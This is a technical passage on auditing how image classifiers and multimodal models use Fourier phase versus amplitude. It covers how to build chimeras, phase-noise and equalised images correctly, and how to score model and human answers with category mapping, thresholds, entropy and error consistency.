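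The auditor first resizes every photograph to the size the model accepts, because the two donors of a chimera must have the same grid of frequencies and resizing later would change the amplitudes. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, cropped each photograph to its largest central square and then shrank it. Squares with an even number of pixels per side are safest for general-purpose software. ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, pads images of any other shape before transforming them, so it returns the spectrum of the padded image instead of the original.

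Hsiao, Ip and Millane, in *Effects of Spectral Amplitude and Phase Errors on Interpretability of Images*, subtract the mean brightness from each image before adding phase noise, because the coefficient at frequency zero is usually far larger than the others and noise there produces large, erratic errors. Different images should also have matching means and contrasts. Geirhos and colleagues discarded the 5% of photographs whose mean brightness was more than two standard deviations from that of the others. De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, instead gave all their pictures the same mean and standard deviation. Their method suits an audit better, because mean and contrast are part of the amplitude information.

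The whole procedure for greyscale images is short:

```
for each photograph:
    crop and resize to the model's input size
    f = pixel values - their mean
    f = periodic part of f              # removes border jumps
    f = f * common_contrast / standard deviation of f
    F = fft2(f);  A = abs(F);  P = angle(F)

for each new image, choose one:
    chimera:    G = A[amplitude donor] * exp(i * P[phase donor])
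    equalised:  G = k * (mean of A over the whole set) * exp(i * P)
    noised:     Z = angle(fft2(new white-noise image))
                D = Z * w / 180                       # width w, or
                D = angle(c + (1 - c) * exp(i * Z))   # weighted mean phase
                D = 0 where a frequency is its own partner
                G = A * exp(i * (P + D))

then:
    g = ifft2(G);  stop if the imaginary part exceeds rounding error
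    g = real part of g + common_mean
    count pixels outside the permitted range, clip them, save as PNG
    reload the file and measure it
```

Each pixel in a white-noise image has an independent random value, so the image's Fourier phases are also random, spread evenly between −180 and 180 degrees. Multiplying these phases by w/180 produces phase noise of width w, which scrambles phase completely at w = 180.

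In amplitude equalisation, the average must run over all classes together. Averaging the cats and the trucks separately would leave each class with its own spectrum, which is the cue that equalisation is supposed to remove. The constant k restores the common contrast and must be the same for every image.

Each noised image also needs its own random noise. Rousselet, Pernet and colleagues (2008), in *Parametric study of EEG sensitivity to phase noise during face processing*, used different noise at every level so that their viewers could not solve the task by recognising the noise pattern. The same precaution applies when training or fine-tuning a model on such images.

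### Why paired frequencies need opposite shifts

The inverse transform gives a real-valued image only if the coefficients at (u,v) and (−u,−v) have equal amplitudes and opposite phases. Chimeras and equalised images satisfy this condition because they take all their amplitudes from real-valued images and all their phases from a single real-valued image. Images with phase noise satisfy it only if the program adds opposite phase shifts to the two coefficients in each pair.

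To see why, take one pair with amplitude A and phases φ and −φ, and write θ for 2π(ux/M + vy/N). Leaving out the constant 1/MN, the pair contributes

A exp(i(θ + φ)) + A exp(−i(θ + φ)) = 2A cos(θ + φ).

Adding δ to the first phase and −δ to the second turns this into 2A cos(θ + φ + δ), a real wave of the same strength in a new position. Adding δ to both phases multiplies the whole sum by exp(iδ):

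exp(iδ) · 2A cos(θ + φ) = 2A cos δ cos(θ + φ) + i · 2A sin δ cos(θ + φ).

Programmers usually keep the real part of the inverse transform and drop the imaginary part. Here the real part is 2A cos δ cos(θ + φ), a wave that has not moved. The error has multiplied its amplitude by |cos δ| and, if δ is larger than 90 degrees, has also swapped its crests and troughs, because cos δ is then negative. With noise of width 90 degrees or less, no wave is flipped, so the faulty program preserves every phase and randomises the amplitudes, which is the reverse of the intended experiment.

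In their supplement, Geirhos and colleagues write that they "added the same phase noise to both frequencies of each symmetric pair" so that the imaginary parts would cancel. Taken literally, this is the faulty procedure, and the imaginary parts would not cancel. But "the same" could mean shifts of the same size and opposite sign, so the description alone doesn't establish which images their networks and viewers saw. In *Generalisation humans DNNs*, the guide to their public repository, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues point to the program that made the images, so anyone who reuses the images can check the sign. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, clearly describe adding noise to half of the coefficients and keeping the symmetry.

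Drawing unrelated shifts δ₁ and δ₂ for the two members of a pair is another mistake. The real part is then

2A cos((δ₁ + δ₂)/2) cos(θ + φ + (δ₁ − δ₂)/2),

so both the amplitude and the phase change. If the shifts cover the full circle, half of the image's power ends up in the discarded imaginary part on average. The methods section of *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* describes randomising the phase of each component and taking the real part, and states that this left the spectral properties unchanged. The statement is true if the program gave paired frequencies opposite phases, which the description leaves open.

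In an image with even sides, four frequencies are their own partners: frequency zero, the maximum frequency along each axis alone, and the maximum along both axes together. Their coefficients must be real, so the program should leave their phases unchanged. *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons* gives a procedure for a sequence of 30 values. Its program draws 14 random phases, keeps the original phases at the two self-paired frequencies, and fills the remaining 14 places with the random phases in reverse order and with opposite signs.

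The white-noise method in the pseudocode gives the right symmetry without this bookkeeping, because a white-noise image is real-valued. Software that stores only half of the spectrum solves only part of the problem, because the first column of that half, and the last column if the width is even, still contain both members of some pairs.

### How much a given noise width distorts an image

The correlation between the original pixel values and the noised ones measures the distortion. Once the mean is gone, waves of different frequencies do not correlate with each other, so each wave contributes only through its own shifted copy. The contribution is A² cos δ, and the correlation is

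r = Σ A² cos δ / Σ A².

This is the average of cos δ, with more weight on the stronger waves. For shifts spread evenly between −w and w, the expected value of cos δ is

(1/2w) ∫ cos δ dδ = sin(w)/w,

where the integral runs from −w to w, and w is in radians. Hsiao and colleagues derived an equivalent result for the relative mean-square error, 2 − 2 sin(w)/w. When two images have the same contrast, this error equals 2(1 − r), so the two formulas agree. In simulations, their average errors fitted the curve almost exactly.

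Wichmann and colleagues used a simpler rule, the cosine of the average size of the shift. Noise of width 90 degrees has an average shift of 45 degrees, so their rule gives cos 45°, or 0.71. The correct value is the average of the cosines, not the cosine of the average, and it is 0.64. The two are related by

sin(w)/w = cos(w/2) · sin(w/2)/(w/2),

and since the last factor is below 1, the rule always overestimates the correlation for widths between 0 and 180 degrees.

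| Noise width | Correlation with original, sin(w)/w | Cosine rule | Correlation if both partners get the same shift | Contrast left if both partners get the same shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 60° | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 90° | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 150° | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

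The rule's error is largest near 120 degrees. Wichmann and colleagues used the rule to match each noise width with a reduction in contrast, so they compared noise of 120 degrees with a contrast of 50% instead of 41%. This slightly favours their finding that phase noise harms recognition more than the matching loss of contrast does.

The last two columns can reveal the symmetry error in a finished set of images. Correct phase noise leaves the contrast unchanged and gives an average correlation of 0.64 at 90 degrees. If the images instead have a correlation of 0.90 and have lost 29% of their contrast, the program has shifted both partners in the same direction.

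Individual images will vary around these averages because a few strong low-frequency waves dominate the sum. For a 224 by 224 pixel image whose power falls exactly as 1/frequency², the standard deviation of r is about 0.03 at a width of 90 degrees and 0.07 at 180 degrees, and it is larger for steeper spectra. A correlation of 0.1 in one scrambled photograph is therefore within the normal range, but an average of 0.1 across a hundred suggests a problem with the scrambling.

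A similar formula applies when the amplitudes change and the phases don't. The correlation between the phase donor, with amplitudes A₁, and the new image, with amplitudes A₂, is

r = Σ A₁A₂ / √(Σ A₁² · Σ A₂²).

If the amplitudes of both donors vary around the same smooth curve as much as those of random noise do, the chimera's expected correlation with its phase donor is π/4, or about 0.79. Phase noise of about 67 degrees would produce the same correlation. Under the same assumption, an equalised image would have a correlation of about 0.89 with its original, because the average spectrum lacks the second donor's irregularities. Real photographs depart from this assumption, so the auditor should compute the correlation for each image to see how much of a model's loss of accuracy could come from general distortion.

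### Mixing in noise by weighted mean phase

Another way to degrade an image gradually is to mix its phases with random ones. Simply averaging the angles fails because angles wrap around at 360 degrees. Phases of 170 and −170 degrees are only 20 degrees apart, but their average is 0 degrees, which points in nearly the opposite direction from both.

The failure also biases the phases towards 0. When a program averages pairs of angles drawn evenly from −180 to 180 degrees, results near 0 are twice as common as they should be. The mixture therefore has a bright spot at the origin, the corner of the image, as an image with all its phases at zero does. In a half-and-half mixture, the brightness there reaches on average 41% of the value it would have if every wave crested there. The original image and the fully random one generally don't have this spot, so the artefact is strongest in the middle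 of the mixing range.

Changing an image's phases can make it almost unrecognisable, even without any noise. The University of Winnipeg's *Digital Image Processing* lecture notes (2022) show an example in which all the phases have been multiplied by 0.25.

This problem may have distorted a published brain-imaging result. According to Wichmann and colleagues, Rainer and colleagues scanned anaesthetised monkeys and found a V-shaped relation between the amount of phase noise and the response of the visual cortex. Dakin, Hess and colleagues (2002), in *What causes non-monotonic tuning of fMRI response to noisy images?*, attributed the shape to an artefact of how the images were mixed.

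Dakin and colleagues' alternative, the weighted mean phase, averages directions instead of angles. It treats the image's phase as an arrow of length c and the random phase as an arrow of length 1 − c, lays the arrows head to tail, and uses the direction from start to finish as the new phase. The components of the combined arrow are

S = c sin φ_image + (1 − c) sin φ_noise

C = c cos φ_image + (1 − c) cos φ_noise,

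and the new phase is the angle whose sine and cosine are in the proportion S to C. The mixing weight c is called the phase coherence. The amplitudes stay as they were, since the program uses only the direction of the combined arrow and ignores its length.

The two-argument arctangent, usually called atan2, is the right function for computing this angle because it uses the signs of both S and C. The ordinary arctangent of S/C cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite. Rousselet and colleagues print a correction of 2π for the case in which S and C are both negative. The correction should be π, because adding 2π is a full turn and leaves the angle 180 degrees off. The printed 2π is presumably a misprint, since their faces were intact at full coherence.

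The method is equivalent to adding a random shift, as the pseudocode does, so its coherence levels can be converted into noise widths. At 50% coherence, the two arrows have equal length and the new direction is halfway between them. The shifts are then spread evenly between −90 and 90 degrees, which is phase noise of width 90. At other levels the shifts are spread unevenly, but the two methods can still be compared by the expected correlation with the original.

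| Phase coherence | Expected correlation with original | Noise width with the same correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.97 | 24° |
| 60% | 0.88 | 50° |
| 50% | 0.64 | 90° |
| 40% | 0.36 | 128° |
| 25% | 0.17 | 153° |

Most of the distortion appears as coherence falls from 60% to 40%, so evenly spaced coherence levels do not give evenly spaced levels of distortion. De Cesarei and colleagues showed people images with noise weights of 40, 60, 65 and 70%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.88, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.22. This leaves a wide gap between the easiest level and the next. They tested networks at 15 levels, from 15 to 85% noise, which covers the gap.

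### Borders that do not match

The discrete Fourier transform treats an image as one tile of an endless repeating pattern, so the right border touches the left border and the bottom touches the top. If a photograph has bright sky at the top and dark grass at the bottom, the transform includes a sharp horizontal edge where the two meet, although the scene has no edge there.

A row of pixels that brightens steadily from 0 to 1 contains no edge, but the Fourier transform treats it as repeating end to end, which creates a sudden drop once per cycle. The amplitude of the kth wave is 1/(πk), so the amplitudes fall with frequency as slowly as those of a typical photograph. In two dimensions, jumps between the left and right borders put this energy near the horizontal frequency axis, and jumps between the top and bottom put it near the vertical axis. Together they form a bright cross in the spectrum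 that comes from how the photographer framed the scene.

Scrambling the phases spreads the energy in the cross over the picture as horizontal and vertical streaks. In a chimera, the streaks come from the image that supplied the amplitudes. A model could learn to associate them with a class, for example if photographs of ships usually have a bright top and a dark bottom.

The simplest way to avoid a jump in brightness between opposite borders is to use objects on a plain background. Rousselet and colleagues cropped photographs of faces to an oval and pasted them on uniform grey, so the borders matched. For ordinary photographs, an auditor can apply a window, which fades the image into its mean brightness towards the borders. This removes the jump, but it also removes whatever was near the edge of the frame and slightly blurs the spectrum.

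Moisan's periodic plus smooth decomposition keeps more of the picture. It splits the image into a periodic part, whose opposite borders match, and a smooth part that accounts for the jumps. The program first makes an array that is zero everywhere except along the borders, where each pixel holds the value of the opposite border pixel minus its own, with the two differences added at the corners. If V is the transform of this array, the transform of the smooth part is

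S(u,v) = V(u,v) / (2 cos(2πu/M) + 2 cos(2πv/N) − 4),

with S(0,0) set to zero. Subtracting the smooth part from the photograph leaves the periodic part. The smooth part varies slowly inside the frame, so the subtraction changes the shading but leaves object edges almost untouched.

The auditor should then use the periodic part for every condition, including the intact one. Adding each photograph's smooth part back after equalisation would restore some of the removed amplitude differences.

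### Pixels outside the permitted range

Image files store brightness between fixed limits, usually 0 and 255, and a Fourier manipulation can produce values outside this range. Clipping replaces these values with the nearest limit. Because it changes only the out-of-range pixels, clipping alters both the amplitudes and the phases, and it creates small flat regions with new edges around them.

The share of pixels that fall outside the allowed range depends on the contrast. Scrambled images have a roughly bell-shaped distribution of pixel values. If the bell is centred in the middle of the range and its standard deviation is a quarter of the range, about 4.6% of pixels fall outside. Halving the standard deviation reduces this to about 0.006%. To reduce clipping, Wichmann and colleagues halved the contrast of all their images before adding noise. Geirhos and colleagues clipped 0.038% of pixels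 in their phase-noise experiment and 0.013% in the one with equalised amplitudes, both small enough to ignore.

It is better to give every image, including the intact ones, the same contrast, chosen low enough to avoid clipping. Rescaling each image separately to fill the pixel range gives every image a different contrast and mean. De Cesarei and colleagues adjusted each degraded picture to span the whole range from 0 to 255. Their originals had a standard deviation of 72, but a bell-shaped distribution whose extremes are seven or eight standard deviations apart would have a standard deviation of only 32 to 36 after this adjustment. The most heavily scrambled pictures may therefore have had about half the contrast of the originals, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy.

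### The histogram changes even when the amplitudes do not

Thomson and colleagues found that randomising phases changed the shape of the histogram. This happens because each pixel of a scrambled image is a sum of many randomly shifted waves, and such sums tend towards a bell curve. A page of black print on white paper, whose histogram has one peak for ink and one for paper, therefore becomes mostly grey.

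Rousselet and colleagues measured this change in their face images, which all had the same amplitude spectrum and overall contrast. At zero coherence the histogram was bell-shaped, with skewness (asymmetry) near 0 and kurtosis near 3, the value for a bell curve on their scale. Skewness and kurtosis both rose with coherence. A model that fails on scrambled images may therefore have relied on the histogram as well as on edges.

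An auditor can give the scrambled image the original's histogram by ranking the pixels in both images from darkest to brightest and replacing each scrambled value with the original value of the same rank. However, this changes the amplitudes. SHINE, a MATLAB toolbox that many perception researchers use, can alternate between matching the histogram and restoring the target amplitudes while keeping the current phases. Each step partly undoes the other, so the result usually satisfies both conditions only approximately, and the last correction is the more exact. An audit of amplitude should therefore end by restoring the amplitudes.

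Matching the histogram can also bring edges back. If the target histogram has two separate peaks, as the printed page does, matching turns most of the noise black or white, and the boundaries between the patches are edges. A model that responds to any sharp boundary will respond to them, even though they weren't in the original. For histograms with strong peaks, it may be better to leave the scrambled image as it is and add a control that shuffles the pixels at random. Shuffling keeps the histogram exactly and destroys all spatial structure. If the model is at chance on the shuffled images, it could not classify them from the histogram alone.

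### Colour

Colour images have three spectra, one for each of the red, green and blue channels. Wichmann and colleagues transformed the channels separately and added the same phase noise to all three. This shifts each wave by the same amount in every channel, so the colours stay aligned.

If a program draws separate noise for each channel, the red, green and blue parts of an edge move apart. The effect is clearest in a black-and-white photograph stored in three identical channels, which turns into coloured blotches. On average, the covariance between two channels is multiplied by (sin(w)/w)², where w is the width of the noise. The correlation between the grey photograph's channels therefore drops from 1 to about 0.41 at a width of 90 degrees, and to 0 at 180 degrees. The new colours could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to edges.

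Replacing the phases of all three channels with the same random phases removes the original phase differences between channels, which helped to determine which colours occur together in a pixel. The program should therefore add the same shift to each channel's original phases. This applies to the weighted mean phase too, because mixing each channel separately with the same random phase gives the three channels different shifts. It is better to compute one shift per wave from the formula in the pseudocode and use it for all three.

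### From the finished image to the model

Saving an image rounds its values to whole numbers. The rounding error is about 0.3 brightness levels per pixel, spread evenly over all frequencies, so it matters most for the weakest waves. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with a standard deviation of 50 levels and power that falls as 1/frequency², the error is about 2% of the amplitude at 112 cycles per image, which is usually harmless.

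JPEG compression is less predictable because it discards detail separately in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Geirhos and colleagues compared JPEG files with PNG files, which store the pixel values without further loss. They found no notable difference for the networks in their colour, noise and "eidolon" (another kind of distortion) experiments. But with low-contrast images, both networks and people did better on the PNG files, and people's accuracy rose by 2.68 percentage points. Geirhos and colleagues used PNG for their phase-noise and equalised images.

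Many programs for running image classifiers resize every picture and then crop it to the centre. In their first experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people images of 256 by 256 pixels but gave the networks only the central 224 by 224. They later shrank the images to 224 by 224, which at least gave people and networks the same picture.

Cropping an image mixes each Fourier coefficient with its neighbours in a way that depends on their phases. Two images with identical amplitudes but different phases will therefore have different amplitudes after the crop. Resizing does less harm, since it mainly multiplies all the spectra by the same smooth curve, but it can also fold fine detail into lower frequencies in a way that depends on phase. The auditor should make the images at the model's exact input size and switch off cropping and resizing. Models with different input sizes need separate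 image sets.

The usual last step before the network is to subtract a fixed number from each channel and divide by another. This does no harm, because the subtraction changes only the channel's mean and the division scales all its amplitudes equally.

On most screens, the light emitted is not proportional to the pixel value, so images with equal Fourier amplitudes in the file may have different amplitudes when people see them on the screen. Wichmann and colleagues calibrated their monitor's brightness and colour with measuring instruments. An auditor comparing a model with people should do the same, or at least report the screen settings.

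### What to measure and publish

The imaginary part of the inverse transform is worth checking before saving the image. In a correct program, it is many orders of magnitude smaller than the image because it contains only rounding error. A larger value means that the paired phases are not opposite. Some programs take the absolute value of the complex result instead of the real part, which hides this mistake and makes negative brightness values positive.

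The other measurements should use the files themselves, after the same loading and preprocessing as the model's inputs, except for the final scaling.

| Measurement | Correct result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the file's amplitudes and the intended ones | About the size of the rounding error | Clipping, JPEG compression, cropping or resizing |
| Average correlation with the original, at each noise width | sin(w)/w | Wrong symmetry, or degrees used as radians |
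| Mean and standard deviation of each image | Equal across the set | Separate rescaling of each image |
| Share of pixels clipped, and by how much | Close to zero | Contrast too high |
| Skewness and kurtosis of the pixel values | Approach 0 and 3 as noise increases | Later histogram matching, or too few strong waves |
| Covariance between colour channels | Unchanged by phase noise | Separate noise in each channel |

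The auditor should report the average and spread of each measurement for every class, because even a small difference between classes could give the model a clue. A small error that is the same in all images does little harm. For a set with equalised amplitude spectra, the auditor should also check the equalisation, for example by training a simple classifier on the amplitudes of the saved files. If the classifier can tell the classes apart better than chance on files it has not seen, the equalisation has failed.

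The images, the program and the random seeds should be public too, since a written description is easy to misread. One reviewer of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, which was published at the NeurIPS conference, complained that phase scrambling never seemed to be defined. Public code should also specify the exact version of any software it uses. Geirhos and colleagues warn users of their repository about a mistake in the software behind another of their distortions. They submitted a correction in August 2016, but the maintainers had not adopted it by May 2018, so anyone who installed the standard version would have produced different images.

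The published set should also include a version of each photograph that has gone through every step except the change to amplitude or phase. These versions have the same size, borders, contrast and file format as the altered images. Comparing a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original photographs shows how much the preparation alone lowers accuracy.

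## Running the test and scoring the answers

The auditor shows the images to the model and records its answers. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred dog breeds, whereas people usually just say "dog". A chat model may write a sentence or refuse to answer. To compare these responses, the auditor needs one set of possible answers for all the models and people tested.

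### One list of categories for every observer

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle. They assigned ImageNet labels to these categories with WordNet, a database of word meanings that lists, for example, the German shepherd as a kind of dog. For each image, they added up the network's probabilities for the labels in each category, ignored labels outside the 16, and took the category with the highest total as the network's answer.

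Adding up the label probabilities within each category favours categories with many labels. If a network gives each of its 1,000 labels a probability of 0.1%, a category with 110 labels gets 11% and a category with one label gets 0.1%. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) kept the 16 categories, which cover 227 ImageNet labels, but averaged the probabilities, which would give both categories in this example 0.1%. The paper explains that averaging is optimal when all 16 categories are equally likely.

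Averaging can also go wrong. If a network assigns 90% to one of 110 dog labels and 2% to the only label of another category, the average for dogs is 0.8%, so the other category is chosen. That choice is best only if the network's probabilities are accurate, which is doubtful for heavily distorted images. It is worth computing both versions to check that the conclusions agree.

Another option is to retrain the network to give the desired answers directly. De Cesarei and colleagues replaced the final layer of each network and fine-tuned the whole network on 3,130 photographs of animals and vehicles. This avoids the mapping, but the network being tested is no longer the original one. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining because it involves many choices that could bias the results.

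A short list of categories can make a model look more capable than it is. Kim and colleagues describe a network whose top guesses for a picture of a cat are, in order, rabbit, cat and dog. If rabbit isn't on the list, the program takes cat as the network's answer and marks it correct. On the cue-conflict images, limiting ImageNet-trained convolutional networks to the listed categories raised the share of correct shape answers from 4% to 20% and of correct texture answers from 21% to 30%. People in these experiments also had only 16 choices, so the short list is right for comparing them with a model. The auditor should also record the model's first choice among all its labels, since that is what it would output in normal use.

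### Image-text models and chat models

An image-text model such as CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, and is trained to give an image and its caption similar lists. The auditor enters a phrase for each of the 16 categories, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the phrase whose list is most similar to the image's as the model's answer. The phrases should stay the same throughout the audit.

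In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave chat models a fixed prompt that listed the categories with letters and requested only the letter of the option that best described the image. They started a new conversation for every image. Some models replied with the category name or a whole sentence anyway. If the letter and the name disagreed, the researchers counted the letter, and if their program could not recover an option, they marked the answer wrong. Since a model may also be biased toward certain letters, an auditor should shuffle the options from image to image and use the same orders for every model.

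Gavrikov and colleagues also asked the models for short descriptions without giving them a list of options. The models named the shape or the texture in 71.0% of cases on average, compared with 78.9% when they chose from a lettered list. The rate was lower because many descriptions were too general to match any category.

The prompt has to be neutral. Gavrikov and colleagues could move the share of shape answers between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt. Instructions also affect people, whose share of shape answers fell from 96% to about 70% when experimenters told them to ignore shape and identify the texture. An audit prompt should therefore not mention outlines, shapes or textures, and people should get the same question as the model.

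Scoring also needs a rule for refusals. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, refused to answer for 131 of 1,280 images, while the other models refused less than 1%. Gavrikov and colleagues note that refusals do not affect their measure of shape preference, which counts only shape and texture answers. This holds only if the model refuses both kinds of image equally often. It is safer to count refusals as wrong answers and report their number separately, without repeating the question until the model answers. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues likewise counted an answer as wrong when a person failed to click in time, which happened in 1.91% of trials.

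### Three outcomes for a chimera

A chimera has no single correct answer. The model can predict the class of the phase donor, the class of the amplitude donor, or neither. Yıldırım reports each outcome as a share of all chimeras, giving a follow rate for phase, a follow rate for amplitude, and a remainder.

Many studies of texture and shape, including *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), instead use the cue-conflict score, a ratio that leaves out answers that match neither cue. The following invented results for 1,000 chimeras show what this ratio can hide.

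| Model (invented) | Phase donor | Amplitude donor | Neither | Phase as a share of answers matching a donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 60 | 800 | 70% |
| B | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% |

Both models have a 70% phase preference, but model A's figure is based on only a fifth of its answers, because it usually recognises neither donor. If there are 16 categories, its other 800 answers are spread over 14 of them, or about 57 per category. Model A chose the amplitude donor's class 60 times, about as often as an unrelated class. It therefore shows a weak tendency to follow phase and no sign of following amplitude, whereas model B clearly uses both.

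Results like model A's are realistic. When Yıldırım exchanged the spectra of raw images, only about 14% of predictions moved to the phase donor.

The "neither" answers are easier to interpret if the model classifies both donor photographs correctly when they are intact. Otherwise, some chimeras are scored as "neither" because the model misclassifies the original photographs. An audit of several models should use donors that all of them classify correctly, so that every model is tested on the same chimeras.

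Each class should also supply the phase as often as it supplies the amplitude. If dogs supplied the phase more often than the amplitude, a model that always answered "dog" would seem to prefer phase. Making two chimeras from every pair of photographs, with the two photographs' roles swapped in the second, guarantees this balance.

### Fitting a threshold to graded noise

For images with phase noise, the correct answer is the class of the original photograph, and the test measures how much noise a model tolerates. Comparing two models at a single noise level can hide a difference between them, because both may be near perfect or near chance at that level. Fitting a curve to each model's accuracy at all noise levels uses more of the data.

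Let x be the expected correlation between the noised image and the original, which is 0 for full scrambling and 1 for an intact image. A common choice for the curve is the Weibull function,

accuracy(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · (1 − exp(−(x/α)^β)).

Here γ is the accuracy on fully scrambled images, λ is the error rate that remains even on the clearest images, α determines where the curve rises, and β determines how steeply it rises. A program searches for the values that make the observed numbers of right and wrong answers most probable. The threshold is the x at which the fitted curve reaches a chosen accuracy.

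Many analyses fix γ at chance, which is 1/16 for 16 categories. In an audit of phase and amplitude, it is better to estimate γ from the data. Fully scrambled images keep their original amplitudes, so a γ above chance means the model can use the amplitudes, or the mean and contrast if these differ between images.

De Cesarei and colleagues had 14 people and four networks classify images as animals or vehicles, then fitted Weibull functions to the answers. They defined the threshold as the noise weight at which accuracy was 80%, and estimated its uncertainty by simulating the experiment 2,000 times from the fitted curves. The threshold was 58.4% for people (95% confidence interval 53.4 to 60.4%) and 41.9% for ResNet-50.

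Noise weight understates the difference between people and ResNet-50, because equal steps in noise weight do not change the image equally. At threshold, the image's correlation with the original was about 0.38 for people and 0.85 for ResNet-50, so the network needed a far more intact image. The human threshold is also uncertain, because it falls in the wide gap between the tested levels of 40 and 60% and so depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

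The meaning of an 80% accuracy depends on the number of categories. With two categories, it is 60% of the way from chance to perfect, and with 16 it is 79%. Setting the threshold halfway between chance and perfect, at 75% accuracy for two categories and 53% for 16, makes different tasks more comparable.

### Response entropy

A model that can no longer recognise the images still has to answer, and often it chooses the same few classes again and again. The entropy of its answers measures this:

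H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in category k. With 16 categories, H is 4 bits if the model uses all of them equally and 0 if it always gives the same answer. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model answers "dog" for 40% of the images, "bird" for another 40%, and divides the rest evenly among the other 14 categories. Its entropy is 2.3 bits, the same as if it used only about five categories equally.

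Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that people's answers to distorted images stayed fairly evenly spread across categories, while the networks increasingly gave certain categories as answers. Under phase noise, ResNet-152 mostly answered "dog" or "bird". Both categories include many ImageNet labels, so adding up the probabilities of those labels may have contributed. But Geirhos and colleagues say class frequency does not fully explain these biases, which also varied with the type of distortion. Under strong pixel noise, the same network almost always answered "bottle".

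Low entropy in the answers suggests a bias towards some categories only if the test has the same number of images in each category. Small samples also lower entropy slightly. Each person gave 160 answers per level of phase noise, and with that many answers, even unbiased guessing would average about 3.93 bits. High entropy doesn't show that a model recognises anything, since random guessing also produces it.

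The entropy of a model's answers can change how its other scores should be read. A model that answers "dog" for nearly every image will get nearly all the dogs right, even if it can't recognise dogs from their amplitudes. The auditor should check how often it also answers "dog" for scrambled images of cars.

### Error consistency

Two observers with the same accuracy may fail on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposed error consistency to measure whether they tend to get the same images right and wrong. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to whether each answer was correct.

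Suppose a person gets 80% of a set of images right and a model gets 60% right. If their successes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so they would agree on 0.56. If they actually agree on 0.70, the error consistency is

κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.14 / 0.44 = 0.32.

A score of 0 means the observers agree no more than their accuracies predict, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. For chimeras, the auditor must first decide which answer counts as correct, for example the class of the image that supplied the phase.

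In this example, the accuracies differ by 20 points, so the person and the model can agree on at most 80% of the images. This limits κ to 0.55. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), large differences in accuracy at least partly explain the low error consistency reported between people and networks.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ more concretely by imagining that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the images and responds independently on the rest. κ equals the copied share if the model and the person have the same accuracy, or if the person is right on half of the images, whatever the model's accuracy. In the example above, a copied share of 44% would produce a κ of 0.32.

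De Cesarei and colleagues divided the observed agreement by the expected agreement instead, which gives 1.25 in this example. That ratio is hard to compare across noise levels. If two observers are each 95% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.905, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.10 even if they fail on the same images. De Cesarei and colleagues point out that this is why their ratio was near 1 for the least degraded pictures.

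Very hard images cause problems too, because errors made by guessing are random. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues left out all conditions in which people's average accuracy was below 20%, including phase noise of 150 and 180 degrees. They also had to collect new human data, because measuring error consistency requires everyone to see the same images, and each person in the 2018 experiments had seen different ones.

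### An amplitude-only baseline

If a model never chooses the amplitude donor's class, it may be ignoring a useful cue, or the amplitudes in these photographs may contain little information about the class. A simple classifier trained only on the amplitude spectra can help distinguish these cases.

An image has about 25,000 amplitudes, too many to fit a simple classifier on a few thousand photographs. The auditor can average their logarithms within each combination of, say, six frequency ranges and eight directions, which leaves 48 numbers per image. A logistic regression then learns to predict the class from these numbers, giving each one a weight for each class. The auditor tests it on photographs not used in training.

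If this classifier gets 35% right with 16 categories, where chance is 6%, the amplitudes are clearly informative. A chimera has the same amplitude spectrum as its amplitude donor, so the classifier gives both the same answer and follows amplitude in 35% of chimeras. A network that follows amplitude in 6% of chimeras is then not using information that the classifier could extract from 48 numbers. If the classifier performs at chance, the same 6% follow rate is little evidence that the network fails to use informative amplitudes. Chance performance doesn't prove that the amplitudes are uninformative, however, because a more complex classifier might find a pattern.

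The auditor can also count only chimeras for which the simple classifier correctly predicts the amplitude donor's class. The amplitudes in these images are known to indicate that class, so if the network uses amplitudes, these images are the most likely to reveal it.

### Amplitude donors from the same class

Accuracy usually falls when an image gets another image's amplitudes. The model may have been using the amplitudes to identify the class, but the exchange also makes the image look odd, which could lower accuracy by itself. To separate the two effects, the auditor can make two chimeras from the same phase donor, one with amplitudes from an image of the same class and one with amplitudes from an image of a different class. Both combine phases and amplitudes from different images, so they are equally unnatural, but the amplitudes suggest a wrong class only in the second.

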